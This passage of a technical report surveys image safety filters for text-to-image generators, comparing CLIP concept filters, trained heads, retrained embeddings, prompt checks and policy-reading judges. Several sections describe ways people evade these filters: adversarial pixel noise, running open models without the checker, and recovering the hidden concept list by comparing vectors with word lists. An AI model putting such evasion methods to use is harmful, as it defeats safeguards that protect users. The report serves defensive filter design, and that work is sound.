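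Qu and colleagues tested how well seven classifiers withstand someone with this access. For each classifier, they took three random samples of 500 images that it had classified correctly. They added either random noise or adversarial noise, which is calculated from the classifier's weights to cause a wrong answer, and kept both kinds small enough to be hard to see. Robust accuracy is the share of altered images that the classifier still gets right.

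They used three methods of calculating adversarial noise. An attacker would choose the most effective one, so the table shows each classifier's lowest result:

| Classifier | Random noise, real images | Random noise, generated images | Adversarial noise, real images | Adversarial noise, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LAION's trained head | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
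| Unsafe Diffusion classifier | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Q16 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 99.9% | 16.3% | 32.4% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 95.9% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

Adversarial noise defeated all five filters almost completely, including NudeNet, the only one not built on CLIP. The samples could include both harmless and unsafe images, so results this close to zero mean the noise also made the filters block harmless images.

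The averages that Qu and colleagues report make the attacks look less damaging because they include the random-noise test. For the checker on real images, the average is 41% with that test and 22% without it. They conclude that building on a large pre-trained model makes a classifier more robust. Against the least effective of the three methods, the CLIP-based classifiers kept between 50% and 71% of their correct answers on real images, compared with 11% for NudeNet. But this advantage matters little if an attacker can use a more effective method.

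Random noise does so little because its effects mostly cancel out. The checker takes in 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. If the similarity score responded equally strongly to each of them, changes that all pushed it in the same direction would have about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) the typical effect of random changes of the same size. Useful thresholds are only a few hundredths above the scores of ordinary harmless images, so the score doesn't have to move far to cross them.

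LLaVA did much better even though it also uses CLIP to process images. This may be partly because the attacker's task was harder, since the noise had to turn a written answer into its opposite within the same limit on computing steps. Qu and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA on their labelled images, and its lowest results were 92.6% on held-out images from *UnsafeBench* and 88.4% on another collection. An attacker who designs noise specifically for that version may do better.

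These results matter most for filters that check uploads, because a hosted generator's output filter receives the picture directly from the generator, before the user can alter its pixels.

### A person who can leave the filter out

The Stable Diffusion model that people download has no safety filter, only warnings against misuse in its model card, as Boykis (2022) points out. The checker is separate software, so it can protect people who want it, such as an app builder or a user who doesn't want to see explicit images by accident, but it cannot stop someone who chooses not to run it.

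Some hosts also let developers turn the checker off. Replicate's *Safety checking* page says the company keeps it on for people who use certain models through its website, but lets developers who connect their own software disable it because it sometimes blocks harmless images. Unless those developers add another filter, their users have none.

For open models, the remaining safeguards have to be in the model itself or in the rules around it. Rando and colleagues argue that removing sensitive images from the training data is probably much more effective than any output filter. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX image generators, describes doing this and then fine-tuning its models to suppress certain concepts. In tests, this fine-tuning reduced successful attempts to create sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, by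 77% to 98%. The tests did not cover people who retrain the model to undo the safeguards, and the company acknowledges that it cannot recall every copy if someone finds a weakness after release.

A licence can also require a filter. *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md* lets people use the model if they maintain content filters or review its output before sharing it. Black Forest Labs says it may check at random whether known deployers of a related model comply. This gives a business a reason to keep the filter, but an anonymous user has little to fear from a random check. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev* page offers that model's unmodified weights under the same licence but without the original page's access gate. Black Forest Labs released its smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't require filters.

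### The argument over the hidden list

The Stable Diffusion developers gave two reasons for publishing the concept vectors without the words behind them. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In the model-card paragraph, natolambert gave only the other reason, which was to make reverse-engineering less likely.

The concepts on the list were easy to recover. Rando and colleagues compared the stored vectors with common English words, obscenities, body parts and Reddit forum names, which took about a minute on a graphics card anyone can rent. Close matches helped them guess longer phrases, and they recovered 15 of the 17 blocked concepts and two of the three special-care concepts exactly. They found the rest in LAION's plain list, which was in a public repository that the checker's developers had not mentioned when someone asked about the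 concepts.

Rando and colleagues compare the filter's concept vectors to password hashes, the scrambled values that websites store in place of passwords. Unlike a good hash, a CLIP vector shows when a guess is nearly right, because related phrases have similar vectors. This similarity can also mislead. Their best guess for "naked child" was "naked person", with a cosine similarity of 0.93, so their reconstruction missed that the filter blocked a concept specifically about children.

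#### Did secrecy protect anyone?

Sparing users explicit words is a fair aim, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't require keeping the list secret. The developers could have put the words in a separate file behind a warning and written "this filter detects only sexual content" in the model card.

Hiding the words did very little to prevent evasion. Dilution works even if the user doesn't know the concepts. Someone with the weights can compute the scores directly from the vectors, and someone who leaves the filter out doesn't need the list. Secrecy is more useful on a hosted service that also keeps its vectors private, because users can then learn about the filter only through attempts that the operator can count.

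Rando and colleagues appeal to the cryptographic rule that a system's security should not depend on keeping its components secret. The rule works for encryption because the method can be public while a key stays secret. A concept filter has no key, so publishing everything about it leaves nothing hidden from an attacker. The rule is therefore a good reason not to treat a downloadable filter as a security barrier, but it doesn't show that a hosted service should publish its exact thresholds.

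#### Did secrecy hide the gaps?

Rando and colleagues also argue that the lack of documentation kept application builders from assessing the risks and adding other safeguards, though they don't give an example of a builder who was misled. A builder could have discovered that the checker ignores violence by testing a few violent images, as Rando and colleagues did. But a builder has to suspect a gap before testing for it, and the name "safety checker" suggests broad coverage.

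A user commenting below natolambert's change asked for a hint of what else the filter detects but got no answer in the thread. Leu and colleagues still treated the concepts as unknown in their audit, two years after the list became public. Replicate says on its page that the safety checker is meant to prevent images of "nudity, violence, and other unsafe content". The page doesn't name the checker, but if it is the Stable Diffusion one, the claim about violence is wrong.

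Hiding the concepts also makes it harder to check a filter for censorship. Testing phrases from a word list can show that some are blocked, but it would miss a blocked political slogan that nobody thought to try. For a downloadable filter, the case for publishing the concept list is much stronger than the case for secrecy.

### What a deployer should do

Anyone who distributes a filter should publish its phrases, exact thresholds and error rates for each category, and state plainly what it doesn't cover. A hosted service can keep the phrases and thresholds private and still publish the rest. OpenAI's card, for example, gives failure rates for nine categories without revealing how to reproduce the failures. When the service blocks an image, it can name the broad category to help honest users but withhold the score, which someone could use to adjust the next attempt.

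Rando and colleagues also recommend a public, regularly updated record of known failures and a contact for reporting new ones. The record could also help attackers. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players attack each other's text-based AI defences and can see the attacks that beat their own. Those attacks succeeded less often after players changed their defences, but players also reused them against others. The study suggests describing the technique without the full attack text, or publishing the text only after the defence has changed. It presents these as hypotheses to test, but they are sensible for image filters. For example, the entry "Misses nudity that covers a small part of a busy scene" identifies what to fix without supplying a working prompt.

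Limits should apply to blocked attempts, since heavy use alone is not suspicious. With a false positive rate of 1.1%, someone who makes 200 harmless pictures a day can expect about two blocks a day. If blocks were independent, such a user would get ten or more in a day about once in 10,000 days. But real blocks cluster, because a swimwear designer or a medical illustrator keeps making pictures that resemble a forbidden concept. Reaching the limit should therefore slow the account down and prompt a review, not trigger an automatic ban.

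Reviewers who look at blocked requests can find failed evasion attempts and harmless images that the filter repeatedly blocks. To find successful attempts, they also need to check a sample of the images that passed, especially those that scored just below a threshold and those that came soon after several blocks on the same account.

Even with these measures, one concept filter should not be the only safeguard. A second filter helps most if it uses a different image network, because two concept lists that use the same CLIP model receive the same misleading embedding.

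## What to use with or instead of fixed thresholds

A builder who cannot get acceptable error rates from any set of thresholds has three options. The one that takes the least work is to keep CLIP's image network and change only the comparison. The others are to retrain the network or to use a check that does not rely on CLIP image embeddings.

### Trained heads

In a concept filter, the concept vector supplies the weights of a simple classifier. A trained head learns its weights from labelled images instead. The simplest kind computes

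p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where x is the embedding, w is a list of 768 weights and b is a single number. Training raises p for images that people labelled unsafe and lowers it for the others.

Because the head learns its weights, it can also use evidence against a match. Take the earlier example of a marble statue, with a cosine of 0.21 with "nude" and 0.25 with "a marble statue", and an explicit photograph with 0.21 and 0.12. A threshold on "nude" treats them alike. A head might learn weights equivalent to

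120 × cosine with "nude" − 60 × cosine with "a marble statue" − 12

This gives the statue a 14% probability of being unsafe and the photograph 99.8%. Someone writing a list of harmless concepts has to think of statues in advance, but a head can learn the distinction from examples.

LAION's trained head gives one score for sexual content, while the Unsafe Diffusion classifier has a separate head for each of its five categories. El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGuard*, reproduce the results of a test that compared it with other image filters. The accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 29% of the images were unsafe, which gives these approximate error rates:

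| Filter | Harmless images blocked | Unsafe images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 15% | 48% |
| Q16 | 31% | 27% |
| Q16 after further training | 10% | 17% |
| Unsafe Diffusion classifier | 5% | 22% |

The Unsafe Diffusion classifier missed fewer unsafe images than the checker and wrongly blocked fewer harmless ones. Its wider coverage probably explains part of the difference in misses but not in wrongful blocks, since more categories give a filter more ways to block a harmless image. However, its training images were probably much like the test images, and it had no such lead on the sexual images in *UnsafeBench*, which came from other sources. A head therefore needs to be trained on images like those it will filter.

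The main drawback is the need for labelled images, with more required for each new category. High scores can also be wrong. El Khader and colleagues wanted unsafe captions for training and began with 36 million LAION entries with an unsafe score above 0.9. They found so many false positives that they kept only entries with a score of 1, leaving 575,000 after removing duplicates. Because LAION's head had scored the images rather than the captions, some of these "false positives" may have been explicit pictures with innocent captions.

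A head adds almost no computation, and it can run on stored embeddings. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) published CLIP embeddings for all 103.8 million images in its training collection, so anyone can apply a new head trained on the same CLIP version without running the image network again. But a head can't recover small details that the embedding has lost, and it inherits CLIP's associations, as LAION's head did when it blocked photographs of women at a high rate.

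### Learned prompts

Q16 is named after question 16 in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks about offensive content. It leaves CLIP unchanged and replaces the text embeddings with two learned vectors, one for safe images and one for unsafe images. Training adjusts both vectors until labelled images tend to lie closer to the correct one. The vectors need not correspond to any words.

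If s is the safe vector and u the unsafe one, both of length 1, Q16 labels an image x unsafe when

x·u > x·s, which is the same as x·(u − s) > 0

Q16 is equivalent to a trained head with weights u − s and a threshold of zero. A builder who wants fewer wrongful blocks can raise that threshold to, say, 0.01.

This method trains only 1,536 numbers, 768 per vector, so it suits a builder with few labelled images. The choice of examples matters a great deal, since further training cut both of Q16's error rates in the table above. Q16 gives only one result per image, so an operator can't allow violence while blocking nudity. It also missed most of the nudity in the HySAC comparison, which is a good reason to pair it with a nudity detector.

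### Retrained embedding spaces

Safe-CLIP, HySAC and ShieldCLIP change CLIP's embeddings. Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP suppress unsafe content by redirecting it towards harmless content. HySAC can both redirect and detect unsafe content.

#### Safe-CLIP

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2024) began *Safe-CLIP* by fine-tuning a language model on 100 hand-checked pairs of captions to rewrite harmless captions as unsafe ones. They then used an image generator to draw the unsafe scenes. This produced 165,000 sets, each containing a harmless picture, its caption, and an unsafe version of each.

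Training moves each unsafe item's embedding towards the original embedding of its harmless counterpart, while other terms in the training loss hold the harmless items in place. For example, a caption about an airplane crashing into a building moves towards one about an airplane in a clear blue sky. When an image generator uses the retrained text encoder, an unsafe prompt is more likely to produce a harmless picture.

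This makes Safe-CLIP a poor basis for a filter. If the training worked perfectly, a violent picture and its peaceful counterpart would have the same embedding, and no threshold could separate them. Systems that describe pictures have the same problem. In an example from *ShieldCLIP*, a vision-language model using the original CLIP described a sink full of what appeared to be blood. With ShieldCLIP, it described a sink filled with water. That description may suit a children's app but would mislead a moderator.

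#### HySAC

HySAC represents safety by the length of a vector, which cosine similarity ignores. It places embeddings in hyperbolic space, where volume grows much faster with distance from the centre than in ordinary space. Training puts harmless captions nearest the centre, followed by harmless images, unsafe captions and unsafe images.

With the curvature of the space set to −1, a vector of length s lies at a distance of

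d = ln(s + √(s² + 1))

from the centre. This distance always rises with s, so a threshold on the length works as a threshold on the distance. To redirect an unsafe search instead of blocking it, HySAC shortens the query's vector to a length typical of harmless content and keeps its direction, which roughly preserves the topic.

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* tests whether a search of a mixed image pool can be steered towards safe or unsafe results. With unsafe captions as queries and the search steered towards safety, the paper's model, HySAC, ranked the matching safe image first 30.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP. When steered towards unsafe results, HySAC ranked the matching unsafe image first 81.1% of the time, compared with 47.7%. A moderator looking for illegal material needs this second kind of search. As a detector, HySAC has fewer misses but more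 wrongful blocks than the other filters in the same comparison.

#### ShieldCLIP

Safe-CLIP's training treats every generated caption and picture as unsafe. *ShieldCLIP*, which shares several authors with Safe-CLIP, labels captions and pictures separately in a new collection of 195,000 sets. In 47.7% of the generated pairs, at least one of the two was harmless. ShieldCLIP redirects only the unsafe items and leaves the harmless ones where they are in the embedding space.

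The first two columns of results below show how many pictures from a Stable Diffusion generator two kinds of judge flagged, using prompts from I2P, a collection of real prompts likely to produce unsafe images. The last two show how often an unsafe search returned a harmful first result:

| Embedding model | Flagged by NudeNet or Q16 | Flagged by LlavaGuard | Harmful result, caption as query | Harmful result, image as query |
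|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 38.1% | 24.8% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 11.5% | 62.9% | 71.2% |
| HySAC | not tested | not tested | 32.1% | 79.4% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 20.8% |

The LlavaGuard column is the fairer test because NudeNet and Q16 had also labelled ShieldCLIP's training images, and it gives the same ranking. The search results come from ShieldCLIP's own collection. On Safe-CLIP's older collection, with captions as queries, ShieldCLIP's lead was much smaller, with a harmful rate of 14.4% against 18.7% for HySAC.

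The separate labels account for part of the improvement. Training ShieldCLIP as if every generated item were unsafe raised the share of flagged I2P pictures from 3.5% to 6.7%.

#### The cost to harmless pictures

A generator with a retrained text network does not black out harmless pictures by mistake, but it may draw them wrongly. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured these errors with TIFA, a test that turns each prompt into questions about objects, colours, numbers and positions and has another model answer them from the generated picture. The original generator scored 76.3, and the version with Safe-CLIP scored 60.1. On questions about food, the score fell from 84.1 to 58.1.

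Common quality measures can hide such losses. FID, for example, compares a set of generated images with real ones, and a lower score is better. *ShieldCLIP* reports that Safe-CLIP raised FID from 14.7 to 15.7, while Yousaf and colleagues report a rise from 17.2 to 33.4. The two tests used different numbers of images, which affects FID, but the scores for the original generator are close enough that this probably doesn't explain the disagreement. ShieldCLIP's own FID was 17.8, and its accuracy at recognising types of food was 79.5%, compared with 88.1% for the original CLIP.

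Yousaf and colleagues trace much of the damage to prompts' vectors moving closer together. For n prompts with vectors zᵢ of length 1 and an average vector z̄, they define the spread as

S = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖² = 1 − ‖z̄‖²

In a large sample, ‖z̄‖² is almost exactly the average cosine between two prompts, so a smaller spread means higher similarities. One retrained network kept only 72% of the original spread and scored 63.1 on TIFA. If unrelated captions originally had an average cosine of 0.51, as in Liang and colleagues' measurement, that reduction in spread would raise the average to about 0.65. A prompt filter using the retrained network would need new thresholds.

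Their own method penalises a loss of spread and tries to keep similar prompts similar. It scored 75.4 on TIFA. On average, 1.2% of unsafe or adversarial prompts produced nudity, compared with 67.6% for the original generator and 38.1% with Safe-CLIP. Suppressing nudity therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy much on harmless prompts.

### Checks on the prompt

#### Latent Guard

Latent Guard still applies a cosine threshold, but to vectors trained to match prompts with concepts. A small added layer compares the concept with each word of the prompt and gives related words more weight. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", most of the weight goes to "murdered", which reduces the effect of the harmless words around it.

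Liu and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts used a listed concept, a synonym, or nonsense text designed to produce the same CLIP embedding. These are the shares of prompts that each method classified correctly:

| Method | Listed concept | Synonym | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
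| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

On 145 concepts absent from its training, Latent Guard scored 86.7%, 82.4% and 81.9%. A builder can therefore edit the list of blocked concepts without retraining, which a trained head doesn't allow. Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier on the same data. Its accuracy on two outside collections of prompts was 73.7% and 65.4%, compared with 79.4% and 70.1% for Latent Guard. Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold on each collection, so Latent Guard's accuracy on new prompts may be lower.

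Checking one prompt against 578 concepts took about a millisecond, compared with 383 milliseconds for the language model. Training took about half an hour on one graphics card.

#### DiffGuard

DiffGuard uses a small language model, rather than a concept list, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. El Khader and colleagues trained three versions, the smallest with 67 million parameters, on roughly 250,000 texts, including image captions, Wikipedia comments and descriptions of film scenes from parents' guides.

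On a collection of 1,433 prompts, the best version of the medium-sized network wrongly blocked 4.5% of the safe prompts and missed 6.1% of the unsafe ones. This version first removed details such as capital letters, punctuation and numbers from each prompt. Without this step, the same network wrongly blocked about five times as many safe prompts (24.5%) but missed only 3.2% of the unsafe ones.

The claim that DiffGuard beats existing image filters is weaker. DiffGuard's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that roughly 70% of the test items were unsafe, but the image filters' figures imply 29%, so the two sets of figures cannot describe the same set of labels. The comparison also covers two different tasks, because DiffGuard judges prompts and the image filters judge pictures.

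#### What a prompt check misses

A prompt check never receives the finished picture. The *ShieldCLIP* data shows how often a caption and its generated picture can differ in safety:

| | Harmless picture | Unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless caption | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Unsafe caption | 30.5% | 52.3% |

A prompt check that agreed with every caption label would still have missed 14% of the unsafe pictures (8.4 of every 60.7) and blocked 78% of the harmless ones (30.5 of every 39.3). For example, a caption about fraud can produce an ordinary office scene, and one about an operating room can produce a disturbing picture of surgery.

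These rates would be different on a normal service, because they come from unsafe captions written on request, generators trained to draw explicit content, and automatic labels. But a prompt check can make both errors on any service, and it doesn't protect against unsafe uploads.

### Judges that read a written policy

A vision-language judge such as LlavaGuard checks a picture against a policy written in ordinary sentences. The policy can allow nudity in medical pictures, an exception that a CLIP phrase can't express reliably. When a decision depends on context, such judges can reduce both wrongly blocked pictures and missed violations. Operators can also change a rule by editing the policy text instead of collecting examples.

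The operator has to check which content the policy covers. In *No Safe Dose*, weapons accounted for 37.5% of the 96,000 generated images that LlavaGuard flagged under its default policy. An operator who wanted to remove only nudity would have discarded those 36,000 images unnecessarily.

LlavaGuard can also give very different results from older classifiers. *ShieldCLIP* reports that NudeNet and Q16 together flagged 24.1% of the images the original generator made from I2P's sexual prompts, while LlavaGuard flagged 44.7%. On images from the shocking-content prompts, NudeNet and Q16 flagged 50.8% and LlavaGuard flagged 28.0%. Without human labels, we can't tell from these figures which was right, but a service that switched classifiers would see a large change in what it blocks.

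These judges' error rates also varied widely in the tests described earlier, so a builder should test a judge with the exact policy and settings the service will use.

The main drawback is the computation required. The LlavaGuard version in *No Safe Dose* has 7 billion parameters and the ShieldGemma 2 version has 4 billion, compared with about 0.3 billion for the image network in the Stable Diffusion checker. With a hosted service, the operator doesn't need the hardware but has to send users' pictures to another company. That company may also change its model, so the operator should regularly rerun a fixed set of labelled images.

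### Combining filters

#### Blocking if any detector objects

For *MONET*, Aubin and colleagues used three detectors of unsafe images and removed every image that at least one of them flagged. This rule lets fewer unsafe images through, because all three detectors would have to miss an image for it to pass, but it also blocks more safe ones, because one detector's false alarm is enough to remove an image.

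Suppose each of three detectors wrongly flags 1% of harmless images and misses 20% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. If any flag is enough to block, then

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − 0.01)³ ≈ 3.0%

false negative rate = 0.20³ = 0.8%

Requiring more detectors to agree has the opposite effect:

| Rule | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1.0% | 20.0% |
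| Any of three | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 48.8% |

Real detectors share some of their errors. If all three missed the same images, the "any" rule would still miss 20% of unsafe images. However much the errors overlap, the rule misses no more unsafe images than the detector that misses the fewest, and it blocks at least as many harmless images as the detector that blocks the most. It works best with detectors that miss different images.

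If 1% of a million images are unsafe, blocking every image that any of three detectors flags would catch 1,920 more unsafe images than using one detector, but it would also block about 19,500 more harmless ones. Those extra blocks are usually acceptable when cleaning training data, where other images can replace the lost ones, but harder to accept on a service where each block interrupts a user.

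The three detectors removed 1.19 million images, about 1% of the roughly 120 million that remained in *MONET*'s collection after an earlier safety step. Aubin and colleagues report no error rates, but they describe images near the cut-off. For one detector, these were mostly mildly unsafe or safe, and often sculptures and paintings. Many of the images that another detector removed were not clearly unsafe.

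They then inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known unsafe images and found no remaining unsafe ones. This is weak evidence that the collection is clean, because the search could only find images that resembled the examples.

Stricter filtering can also have diminishing returns. In *No Safe Dose*, removing the 1.2% of training images that LlavaGuard flagged reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6% on a test of mostly adversarial prompts. Removing everything that any of four judges flagged, about 15% of the images, reduced it only to 13.6%. The last three points required removing more than ten times as many images as the first four.

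#### Using a cheap filter first

A service can also run a cheap filter on every image and send only the matches to a slower judge. Suppose that a CLIP filter with low thresholds flags 10% of harmless images and misses 3% of unsafe ones. The judge then blocks 10% of the harmless images it receives and misses 10% of the unsafe ones. Together they give

false positive rate = 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

false negative rate = 1 − 0.97 × 0.90 = 12.7%

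If 1% of a million images were unsafe, the judge would receive 108,700 images. At the $20 per 1,000 images that GPT-4V cost in the *UnsafeBench* test, checking them would cost about $2,200, instead of $20,000 for the full million. That price is from 2024, but the 89% saving holds at any price per image.

The judge's error rates have to be measured on images that the first filter flags. The harmless images in that group resemble unsafe ones, so the judge will probably block a larger share of them than of harmless images in a random sample. The judge also can't catch an unsafe image that the first filter has passed.

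### Matching the method to the situation

Someone cleaning a large dataset can tolerate wrongful removals but needs a filter that uses very little compute per image. A consumer service has to keep both wrongful blocks and missed images rare, and it can run a slower check on doubtful pictures. An offline tool has to run on the user's own computer, where a large judge model may not fit and a hosted service is unavailable. A search engine can return a harmless alternative instead of refusing a request.

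| Situation | Main method | Useful addition | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk data cleaning | Trained heads on stored embeddings, removing what any of them flags | A policy-reading judge on borderline images | Removing far more pictures of some groups than of others |
| Consumer image service | A sensitive CLIP filter on finished pictures, with a policy-reading judge for matches | Latent Guard or DiffGuard before generation | Small unsafe details that never reach the judge |
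| Offline tool | A trained head on CLIP | Concept thresholds for categories without labelled examples | Errors on pictures unlike the training examples |
| Image search | ShieldCLIP to redirect searches, or HySAC to redirect and detect | A separate detector that uses another image network | Less accurate results for harmless searches |
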